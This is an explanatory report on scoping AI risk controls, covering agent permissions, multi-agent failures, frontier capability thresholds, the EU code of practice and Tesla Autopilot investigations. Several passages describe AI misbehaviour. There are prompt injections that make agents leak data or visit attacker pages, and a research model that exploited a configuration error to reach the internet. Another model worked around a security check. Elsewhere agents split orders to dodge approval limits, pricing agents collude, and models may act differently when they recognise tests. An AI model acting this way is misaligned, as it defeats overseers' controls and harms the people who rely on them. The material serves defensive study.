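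Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, in less time and for less money. These results are encouraging, but Leveson and Thomas have an obvious interest in the method's success. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) reports that a more formal version of the fourth step is more rigorous and repeatable and frequently catches previously unknown flaws, but takes longer to teach because it has more steps and rules.

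STPA also gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas think that software and people do not fail randomly in the way probability estimates require. A company can still rank the problems by the losses they lead to, but if it can afford only two of the four controls in the table, it will have to judge for itself which mistakes are most likely.

### When AI falls outside a safety function

A control structure also shows whether an AI system is part of the equipment that keeps people safe or runs alongside it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report numbered TR 5469, makes this distinction central. A *safety function* is intended to achieve or maintain a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. In a factory boiler, one safety function shuts off the burner when the pressure gets too high.

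The identical Indian edition, Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), has an example classification with six usage levels. For the boiler, they might look like this:

- **A1:** AI in the safety system can decide by itself to shut off the burner.
- **A2:** AI in the safety system checks the pressure sensor for faults but makes no automated decisions about the burner.
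- **B1:** Engineers use AI only while developing the safety system, but the function they develop with it can make automated decisions.
- **B2:** Engineers use AI only during development, for example to suggest tests, and it leads to no automated decisions.
- **C:** AI adjusts the burner to save fuel. It is not part of the safety function, but it affects how often the pressure approaches the limit.
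- **D:** AI forecasts the fuel bill and cannot affect the safety function.

The other half of the classification concerns the technology. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under existing safety standards. In Class II, they need additional methods, such as extra testing. In Class III, no known methods could reduce the risk enough when the report came out in January 2024. One product can contain components from several classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

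There is therefore no accepted way to use Class III technology in the system at levels A1 to C. At level D, the existing standards are enough for any class. Level D is also the only level where the AI may keep learning while in use. So a factory that wants to use a large neural network near a boiler has a strong incentive to keep the network separate from the shut-off.

For level D, the Bureau of Indian Standards requires "sufficient segregation and behaviour control", such as a sandbox or a hypervisor, which is software that keeps programs on the same computer apart. The fuel forecaster would not qualify for level D if a fault in it could slow the computer that runs the shut-off. It would arguably also move to level C if operators started using its forecasts to decide how hard to run the boiler.

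TR 5469 is about injury and damage to health, property or the environment. It was not written for payment agents, but the same reasoning is useful for them. If the payment service enforces a ceiling that the agent cannot change, the company can rely on it without understanding the model, but it has to trust the model as well if the agent can raise the ceiling.

A technical report gives information, not requirements. ISO/IEC's planned successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is meant to have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. It was still in draft in early 2025, so developers should check its current stage before citing it in a contract.

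### What an agent can reach and decide

NIST's overlays for agents are unfinished, and the OECD only notes that harmless systems can become harmful when they interact. IMDA gives much more detailed advice in version 1.5 of its agent framework, published in May 2026. The framework distinguishes two properties of an agent. The *action-space* is the range of actions the agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions for using them. *Autonomy* is how freely the agent can decide what to do, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

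An agent can have a large action-space but little autonomy, or the reverse. In IMDA's example, one programming agent can search and read any file without asking but cannot change anything, while another can browse the web and modify files but needs a person's approval at each step. The action-space is hardest to limit for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, because they can use almost any program a person could.

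IMDA lists five factors that affect the impact of a failure:

- the field and task
- access to sensitive data
- access to external systems
- the scope of the agent's actions, including whether it can change data or only read it
- whether anybody can reverse those actions

Five more affect the likelihood:

- the agent's autonomy
- the complexity of the task
- exposure to external systems
- whether an outside party provides or operates the agent
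- the complexity of the whole system

More than half of these factors concern connections. One factor can also make another worse. For instance, access to customer data is riskier if the agent has a permanent memory, because the agent can carry the data from one conversation into another.

The company can then limit the agent's tools, autonomy and area of impact. IMDA recommends least privilege for tools, which means giving the agent only those it needs. For example, a programming assistant that already has up-to-date software manuals may not need to search the open web. To limit autonomy, the company can make the agent follow a fixed procedure. Bank of Singapore's agents draft memos on where a customer's wealth came from, but they run only when a predefined workflow starts them, and staff make the decisions. To limit the area of impact, the company can run risky tasks in a closed environment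 and prepare a way to take the agent offline.

For all three, IMDA prefers limits in software to instructions in a prompt. A model may ignore instructions, and prompts vary between users, whereas access controls are the same for everyone. If a payment must follow a delivery check, building that order into the workflow is more reliable than telling the agent to follow it. Where only a less reliable limit is possible, the company should add monitoring or human review.

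An organization can also add connections gradually. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced two programming agents in October 2025. At first, only its own employees could use them, only on low-risk systems, and without Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. GovTech is now allowing approved servers one at a time, beginning with the one for Figma, a design program.

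### Whose permissions the agent uses

Permissions are harder to set when an agent works for several people. Suppose the payment agent may pay up to €5,000, and a clerk named Maria may approve up to €2,000. If the service checks only the agent's limit, Maria can use the agent to make payments that she could not make herself. Under IMDA's rule of thumb, people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. The limit for a payment on Maria's behalf is therefore the lower of the two:

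min(€5,000, €2,000) = €2,000.

To enforce this, the service has to identify which agent is making the request and for whom. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity tied to a person, department or supervising agent. Records should show whether the agent acted independently or for a particular user. A central register helps the company find forgotten agents and withdraw their access. Permissions should expire after a set time or when the session ends, and agents should not be able to pass them on.

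Existing identity systems handle this poorly. They are usually built for one person with a fixed set of permissions, whereas an agent may serve Maria and her manager in the same minute, then create three smaller agents to help. Developers are working on standards for such cases, but in the meantime a company may have to choose between a simple set-up and a flexible one that it cannot control.

Companies can test whether these boundaries hold. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, tested an internal system of the property company City Developments Limited with seven user accounts across four subject areas, or 28 combinations. The testers logged in with restricted accounts and gradually asked indirect questions about other areas, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue, because a system may block access to a file and still reveal its contents. They compared the answers with those authorised users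 received.

### Following untrusted data

A system can be unsafe even when each agent has least privilege, because data can travel along several permitted links in a row. IMDA recommends *taint tracing*, which means mapping every route that untrusted data could take through the system.

For the payment agent, the map might start with an invoice that arrives by email. The agent reads it, saves the bank details in its memory and uses them in a payment order the next day. An attacker who sends a false invoice can therefore influence a payment without access to the payment service. The company could mark all data from the email as untrusted and have the payment service accept only account numbers that a clerk has confirmed by telephone.

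In 2025, the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent whose links let it read private data, receive untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. An instruction hidden in the content can make the agent send out the data. Removing any one of the three links blocks that route, so the company can remove the one it needs least.

Google and Singapore government agencies tested a related attack on agents that operate a computer. One agent tested the safety of other companies' chatbots, so it had to read whatever they wrote. The testers built a malicious chatbot whose replies sometimes made the agent open arbitrary web addresses. A list of permitted websites would stop most of these visits, but not visits to a page that an attacker controls on a permitted site.

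### How two companies drew the lines

IMDA's case studies show how companies apply these ideas, but they are the companies' own accounts. Dayos scored its IT requests on severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review, which led to three levels of autonomy.

| Share of requests | Examples | Severity and reversibility | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Low severity, fully reversible | Propose a solution and carry it out once the user confirms |
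| 30% | Changes to accounting categories, failed connections | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, new software releases | High severity, hard to reverse | Nothing |

Dayos has the agent work differently at each level. For a password reset, the agent and the user go back and forth until the request is closed. For a failed connection, the agent checks logs, queries the connected systems and writes up the likely cause. Dayos may later let the agent do some of the most serious work if safeguards, such as checks by other agents, prove effective.

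The scoring is sensible, but "fully reversible" looks too generous for access requests. Dayos can withdraw access in seconds, but that does not undo the disclosure if someone has already read a salary list. The user is also a weak check, since someone seeking improper access will confirm the agent's proposal. Reviewers audit only a sample of these requests every two weeks, so a mistake could go unnoticed for that long or indefinitely. Dayos puts permission changes in the most serious group, which would solve much of the problem if the agent can reliably tell them from routine access requests.

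MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, assigns its agents to five levels of independence and requires more review at higher levels. By default, agents that come with other companies' software may work only within their own platform. For example, an agent in a personnel program could answer questions about holidays but could not open a clinical trial database. MSD reasons that vendors test their agents on their own platforms, but few people have thoroughly tested what happens when an agent crosses into another.

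This rule is useful because MSD can apply it without knowing how each vendor's agent works internally. But employees may have to move information between platforms themselves, and some will probably find less secure ways to do it. MSD gives no figures on how many problems the rule has prevented or how much work it has added.

### How groups of agents fail

A mistake can also spread between agents that have all the right permissions. IMDA describes four main patterns:

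- **Miscoordination:** Agents interpret the same request differently and work towards different goals.
- **Conflict:** A customer service agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while another agent blocks them to protect revenue.
- **Collusion:** Competing shops' pricing agents observe each other's prices and settle on higher ones, although nobody told them to.
- **Cascades:** One agent invents a stock figure, and others order far too much or too little because of it.

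*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) explains how an organisation can look for such failures among agents it controls. The paper, from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, groups the failures somewhat differently. The examples below are its hypothetical cases.

| Failure | Example | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
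| Cascading errors | A forecasting agent reads 10,500 units as 105,000, and others buy materials and book lorries | Insert the error in a simulation and measure the total cost |
| Poor communication | An engineering agent calls an electrical substation "stable", and a publicity agent announces that it is fixed | Search the messages for ambiguous terms |
| Shared weaknesses | Five fraud detectors built on one model all miss the same trick | Give all five the same new frauds and compare their answers |
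| Conformity | Agents adopt the first confident proposal | Plant a wrong answer and count how many agents abandon a correct one |
| Misjudging other agents | One agent orders more stock while another raises prices and drives buyers away | Have each agent predict what the others will do |
| Mixed motives | One agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, and another splits its orders into $9,999 pieces | Simulate several months and compare each agent's targets with total profit |

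Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, from simple simulations to an isolated copy of the real system, a small pilot and finally full use with monitoring. Each stage exposes the organisation to more harm, so it makes sense to find the worst problems early. A pilot can still mislead, because the extra staff who watch it may quietly correct mistakes that nobody would catch later.

They also suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor. If agents fail in 0.2 per cent of simulated cases and the factor is 5, the organisation should plan for 1 per cent. The factor depends on how realistic the simulation is, and there is no formula for choosing it. It also does not help when the simulation shows no failures, since five times zero is still zero. If the true failure rate were 0.3 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent runs would be

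(1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05.

A clean result in 1,000 runs is therefore weak evidence against a failure rate of 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a company that processes 10,000 invoices a month would have 30 failures. This is one reason to insert errors deliberately instead of waiting for them.

When Reid and colleagues wrote in July 2025, there was little public data on real failures. An organisation can gather some evidence of its own by giving a single agent the same work as the team of agents, as they recommend. If the team does no better, the best control may be to use only one agent. How the agents are connected also affects what goes wrong. A central coordinator that divides the work poorly affects every agent below it, while agents that discuss a problem as equals are more prone to groupthink.

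The organisation has to test each agent separately as well as examine the links between them, because every team of agents inherits its members' weaknesses, such as misreading charts.

Anthropic's more recent *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but do worse as long-term colleagues with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. These findings support IMDA's advice that agents exchange structured messages instead of free text and share as little memory as possible.

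Large groups of agents can succeed under the right conditions. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using general tools, a shared database and several layers of safety controls. Mathematics suits such a group unusually well because a computer can check every step of a formal proof, whereas no program can check with the same certainty that a company owes a supplier €4,200.

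### Too many interactions to predict

One objection is that nobody can analyse all the links in a large system. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so five agents have 10 pairs and 1,000 have 499,500. The number of possible sequences of actions grows much faster. If five agents each choose among ten actions, there are 10⁵ combinations in one round and 10²⁰ after four rounds. Both IMDA and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially, and testing can cover only a tiny share of them.

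The best answer is to restrict the links instead of trying to predict everything that might pass through them. If 1,000 agents may communicate only through one coordinator, there are 1,000 links to guard instead of 499,500. The company can go further and limit the few links that lead to serious harm. Suppose the payment service refuses to pay out more than €20,000 a day, and staff compare its payments with the invoices every two days. The agents' mistakes can then cost at most about

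€20,000 × 2 = €40,000

before somebody has a chance to notice. This limit holds whatever the agents write to one another, provided that they cannot change it and have no other way to pay.

The limit has to apply to the total, because the loss depends on it. A ceiling of €5,000 on each payment would do little against an agent that makes 100 payments, just as the $10,000 threshold failed to stop the agent that split its orders. STPA is useful here because it directs attention to the loss as well as the individual order.

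Restrictions work less well when the content of a permitted message causes the harm. A structured message can still contain a wrong stock figure. The receiving system can reject an order ten times larger than usual, but it will probably accept one that is 20 per cent too large. Some harmful interactions do not need a private link. Competing shops' pricing agents, for example, can observe each other's public prices, and neither shop can cut that connection alone.

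Restrictions also remove useful connections. Stability Solutions gives its internal agents broad access so that they can, for example, warn engineers that an upgrade would clash with a marketing campaign. A strict rule against sharing information between departments would prevent such warnings. To decide whether a connection is worth the risk, a company has to know what the agents are for. Applying least privilege also requires this knowledge, because the minimum access depends on the task.

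## Starting from what the model can do

The developer of a general-purpose AI model cannot work out the minimum access the model needs for its task, because it has no particular task. The language model behind the hospital chatbot might also mark essays, pay suppliers and run inside thousands of products its developer has never heard of.

Before release, the developer knows little about the products that will be built on its model, but it can test what the model can do. If the model is very bad at finding flaws in banking software, it will be of little use to a bank robber in any product. A declared purpose doesn't give this protection, because a robber will ignore it. It is also more efficient for one developer to build safeguards against bioweapons than for every small company that uses its model to hire a biologist.

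For these reasons, many developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models, think a model's capabilities should determine its minimum safeguards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models takes the same approach. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts the responsibility mainly on developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that whether somebody can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

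The argument is about a few kinds of extreme harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, in one incident. Unfair essay marks are far below that level, so a developer could follow the framework fully and do nothing about them.

### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in the policies of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

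The developer chooses a kind of severe harm, works out how a model could contribute to it, and then describes the dangerous ability precisely enough to test for it. OpenAI does this in three tiers, shown here for two of its four kinds of risk.

| Tier | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps about as much as public sources, or gives some technical help with known methods | Gives little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts |
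| 2 | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems by itself, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process with lab equipment and no human help |

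"Meaningful" help to a novice means help beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. The fixed year matters because small gains between models can add up. If each new model raised a novice's chance of success by one percentage point, a developer who compared each model only with the previous one would see no alarming release, but after ten releases the chance would have risen by ten points.

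The next step is to test the model. Having a novice build a weapon would be unsafe, so OpenAI uses proxies, which are safer tasks that call for similar skills. It decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached a new tier. A low score can help rule this out, but a high score does not prove it because, for example, breaking into a practice network is easier than breaking into a guarded one. OpenAI therefore also considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, before making an overall judgement.

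Scores near a threshold are hard to interpret. Suppose a company decides that solving 60 per cent of its practice attacks would suggest Tier 2, and its model solves 52 per cent of 200 attacks. The 95 per cent margin of error is about seven points, so the model's true success rate on such tasks could be as high as 59 per cent. A cautious company might start preparing the stronger safeguards once its model scores 50 per cent. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

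The last step is to attach safeguards to each level. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. Safeguards during development make sense because a model that can break into well-protected systems by itself is dangerous even if the developer never releases it.

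OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which closely resembles Tier 3 in the table. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is rated Critical for cybersecurity but only High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). One model can therefore need stricter safeguards for some subjects than for others.

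### Thresholds that companies can rewrite

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required (Anthropic, 2023). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

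Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. The company now publishes safety goals and regular risk reports on its models. A clarification in April added that Anthropic remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. This is a much weaker promise than the first version's, because any company is already free to pause.

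Small changes in wording can also move a threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. This could mean either that AI capabilities overall improve twice as fast or that each researcher gets twice as much done. The April update specified the first meaning. If a model doubled researchers' output but their experiments still had to wait for computers, progress might speed up by only a third, and the model would be below the threshold.

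In May, Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to more closely match the danger it is concerned about. Developers learn from testing, so some revisions are surely improvements. But a company also has an incentive to raise a threshold when its next model is about to cross it. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most new versions, so outsiders can at least see what changed.

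OpenAI is changing its approach too. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August that the company considered its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed in September that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case like those for automated vehicles, though OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation safety cases will be hard. A safety case would help because a model just below a threshold can be nearly as dangerous as one just above it.

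These policies started as voluntary promises but now have some legal weight. GovAI considers them a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI uses its governance framework as both the document California requires and the public summary under the EU code.

### The EU code and the return of context

The AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties. Providers can sign the code or show compliance by other means. They can rely on the code until a harmonised standard exists, but signing it does not give them a presumption of compliance, as following such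 a standard would.

A provider that signs the chapter goes through five main steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
2. It analyses each risk through model tests, outside information and scenarios of how harm could happen.
3. It compares the results with risk tiers that it set beforehand and decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin.
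4. It adds safety and security measures, and does not go ahead with the release if the risk remains unacceptable.
5. It reports its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office.

The tiers must be measurable, and the provider must define them in terms of capabilities, although it may add other measures. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider also estimates when it will reach that tier, which gives it time to build safeguards first. But the code does not limit how dangerous a tier may be. As with the draft standard for high-risk systems, the provider decides what level of risk is acceptable.

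Up to this point the chapter follows the capability approach, and it applies only to models, not the systems that contain them. But one of its principles is that providers should also consider the system around the model, other software that may include the model, and the computing power available when it runs, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. The chapter's list of sources of risk also includes all four scoping inputs.

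| Scoping input | What the provider considers | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | How people use the model, and how the provider expects them to | A model sold to programmers needs tests on long coding tasks |
| Application | Numbers of business customers and end users; likely attackers; vulnerable groups | A popular companion app may need protections for lonely teenagers |
| Environment | Release channel, computing power, human oversight | A filter on the provider's own servers does nothing for a downloaded copy |
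| Interactions | Tools, other AI systems, physical systems | A command line lets the model carry out an attack that it could otherwise only describe |

The number of users matters even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer once in ten million conversations. At 100,000 conversations a day, that happens about once every 100 days. At 100 million, it happens about ten times a day, so a safeguard that seemed excessive for the smaller service may be essential for the larger one.

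Context also affects the tests. Under the chapter, testers should give the model tools and software like those it will have in use, based on the provider's planned systems and on how companies already use similar models. If a provider plans to sell a programming agent that can run commands, testing only the model's answers to questions about hacking would miss much of the danger. This requirement follows the same reasoning as operational design domains, so the range of actions an agent can take matters even in a framework that starts from the model.

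### Choosing who gets access and where the model runs

The release channel is one of the few parts of the setting that a developer controls. The code's suggested measures include giving access only to vetted users at first, widening access gradually and delaying public release of the model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model.

Anthropic described a plan for such access in October 2024. Most people would use Claude with the standard safeguards, including *classifiers*, which are smaller AI models that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Some legitimate users, such as safety testers, need answers that these filters would block. Anthropic planned to relax the safeguards for these users after checking that they were trustworthy and that their intended use was beneficial. This check would serve as a compensating control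 for the relaxed filters.

So purpose matters even in a plan that starts from capability. The model is equally capable for a safety tester and a stranger, but Anthropic has evidence about what the tester wants to do. A vetted user can still lie, change plans or lose control of an account, so the company needs to monitor vetted users too.

OpenAI also changes its controls as a model moves between settings. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, use by employees and release to the public. EconoTimes reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move.

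| Setting | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers, with no live internet during training | Monitors track all activity by the most capable models; work pauses automatically if a model gets online; a central system can stop its output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt the job |
| Use by employees | The internet and company systems | Earlier tests of the model's behaviour and of whether monitors detect unsafe actions; monitoring of every use that involves tools |
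| Public release | Outside users and their systems | More safety tests; a review of alerts from internal use; outside tests of the most capable models and their protections against misuse |

The model may be the same in all three rows, so its capabilities alone cannot explain the differences. Researchers can do without the internet during training, and removing it is a simple way to limit damage. Employees often need the internet for their work, so OpenAI has to rely more on monitoring. Employees are less likely than the public to want help with a crime, which is presumably why protection against misuse gets more attention at the last stage.

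OpenAI adopted the internet rule after two incidents. In July, an incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, showed that isolated computers alone could not contain highly capable models. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its strongest models because a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the new rule on 23 October. OpenAI now tests the barriers by having teams of its own models try to escape, but it does not claim that the barriers are impossible to breach.

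Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also distinguishes between internal and external use. It finds that some forms of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, are less likely to cause a catastrophe through outside customers' use than through use inside Anthropic. That seems plausible, since a model used internally may be able to reach the company's code and help build the next model. A developer that scoped controls only for its public product would overlook the setting where these forms of misalignment are more dangerous.

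A developer can also withhold a model from release. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

### Whether a model can be safe by itself

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model can be safe or unsafe only in a particular setting. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

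Phishing is Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example. A criminal and a bank's marketing department might both ask a model for a friendly email inviting customers to update their accounts, and the text can be identical. The criminal's email is harmful because it links to a false website, and the criminal can add that link after the model writes the text. Refusing both requests would deny the bank a legitimate email, while accepting both would help the criminal. More training cannot solve this, because the model lacks the relevant information. An email provider that can see the sender and the link is better placed to stop the fraud, so Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be outside the model.

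They are also sceptical of legal thresholds based on training computation, and think policymakers have no meaningful basis for choosing a number. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a rough measure, because a developer can improve a model after training by giving it better tools or more time to work on each answer, without bringing it any closer to the threshold.

A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but argues against a blanket rule. Some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and developers have to decide case by case.

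The case for safeguards in the model is strongest when an ability is dangerous in nearly any setting. Few people have a good reason to ask for complete instructions for making a new pathogen, and giving them to the wrong person once could kill thousands. Refusing everyone would inconvenience a handful of researchers, who could apply for vetted access.

The case for starting from capabilities is even stronger when a developer releases a model's weights. If the hospital's chatbot starts giving dangerous advice, the hospital can switch it off, but a developer cannot recall published weights. People can run copies on their own computers, without filters or monitoring, and train them to stop refusing requests. The developer therefore has to judge before release what the worst likely user could do with the model, and the model's capabilities are the best evidence for that judgment.

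Finding software flaws is a harder case than phishing or pathogens. A bank's security team needs the same ability a thief would use, and a thief could do enormous harm with it. Removing it from the model would leave defenders worse off, especially if criminals can get a similar model elsewhere. Restricted access is probably the best compromise, and it requires knowing what the model can do and who is using it.

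OpenAI's own framework is partly consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. For harmful manipulation, such as election interference, OpenAI considers monitoring after release better suited to many of the risks than testing the model beforehand. Whether a persuasive message is harmful depends on who sends it, to whom and how often, much as with phishing. Thresholds seem most useful for the few abilities whose misuse could be catastrophic and irreversible, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing for the much larger number of everyday harms.

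### How well tests predict behaviour in use

The capability approach also depends on tests that reveal what a model can do. Few public studies systematically compare test results with behaviour after release, so most of the evidence comes from developers' own reports. That evidence suggests the tests are useful but can miss a great deal.

One reason is that testers may not get the best out of a model. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step. Repeated attempts can make a large difference. If a model finds a working attack in 2 per cent of independent attempts, a test with one attempt will usually show nothing. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a chance of

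1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

of succeeding at least once, and can easily tell which attempt worked. Better software around the model can raise its abilities further after release. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what the model can do.

If testers make only a weak attempt to draw out a model's abilities, the model can look safer than it is. A low score therefore helps to rule out a dangerous ability only if the testers tried at least as hard as a determined attacker would. Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is if they use an easy proxy for the ability in question.

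Tests can also become too easy. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model to avoid relying on that judgement alone. Its August risk report lists further reasons for doubt. Abilities may change suddenly as models grow, and models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will be misleading.

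Even with an accurate measure of a model's abilities, a developer would not know how the model will use them. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after the model worked around a security check. Each step could look acceptable by itself, although the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI has since created new tests based on such incidents and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. The tests should catch similar behaviour in later models, but they exist only because the company first saw the problem in use.

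A single round of tests before release is therefore a weak basis for safeguards that must last for years. The EU code deals with this by having providers run lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, as *Transparency, copyright, security*, by the law firm Kennedys, explains. Providers also review their whole framework at least once a year, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate.

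## Do declared limits hold once a system is in use

A developer can keep testing its model after release, but limits on a system's purpose, operating conditions and connections also depend on what other people do. Drivers choose which roads to take, hospitals choose which patients a model scores, and programmers choose which passwords an agent can find. If they go beyond the stated limits, or if the software cannot detect where a limit is, the developer's controls no longer fit how people use the system.

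### Driver assistance outside its intended roads

Tesla's Autopilot is the best-documented case of a written limit on operating conditions that was mostly not enforced. Autopilot steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Tesla said in its manual that the steering function was for controlled-access highways, which have ramps instead of junctions, but the software let drivers use it on many other roads. It checked drivers' attention mainly by sensing light force on the steering wheel.

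The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021. The next year it reported that in about a quarter of 106 crashes, the main factor was that the driver had used Autopilot in conditions the manual warned about, such as rain, ice, or roads other than limited-access highways.

The investigation eventually covered 956 crashes in which someone alleged that Autopilot was on. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the front of the Tesla hit something in its path in 211 of them, killing 14 people. In another 145, the car lost its grip on a slippery surface. One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Tesla hit a lorry turning across a rural highway. The road had cross traffic, which controlled-access highways do not have.

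The requirement for an attentive driver did not hold either. NHTSA had enough data on 109 of the frontal crashes to work out how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 it was at least five seconds. A car at 100 km/h covers about 139 m in five seconds, but a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in about 97 m. Yet these drivers had met Tesla's criteria for paying attention, which suggests the criteria measured the wrong thing.

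In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles to change their software. The electric-car news site Teslarati reported that the changes included extra checks when drivers used the steering function outside controlled-access highways, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla still did not block the function on those roads. Consumer Reports then tested a car with the cabin camera covered and one hand on the wheel. Quartz reported that the car neither limited Autopilot nor warned the driver to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second investigation, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), into whether the recall had done enough to address misuse and use in unsuitable environments.

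More recent investigations concern Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which also works on city streets but still needs a driver's supervision. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million cars with the system. The agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations such as running red lights, and these included 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a republished Xinhua story. Tesla intends the system for streets with traffic lights, so a stricter limit on road types would not have prevented these violations.

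NHTSA opened another investigation in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, and expanded it in March 2026 to about 3.2 million vehicles. It was concerned that the software had failed to detect when glare, fog or dust impaired the cameras, or had warned the driver only just before the crash. In this case Tesla did have a monitor for the limit, but it missed conditions it was supposed to detect.

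Ford's BlueCruise, by comparison, uses software to enforce its limit on roads. It allows hands-free driving only on mapped highways, so a driver can't use that mode on a rural road like the one in Warrenton. A camera also checks where the driver is looking. But restricting hands-free driving to these highways did not make it safe enough there. In two fatal crashes in 2024, Fords in hands-free mode hit stationary cars at night on highways where Ford permits its use. NHTSA upgraded its investigation of those crashes in January 2025.

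### Robotaxis that enforce their own limits

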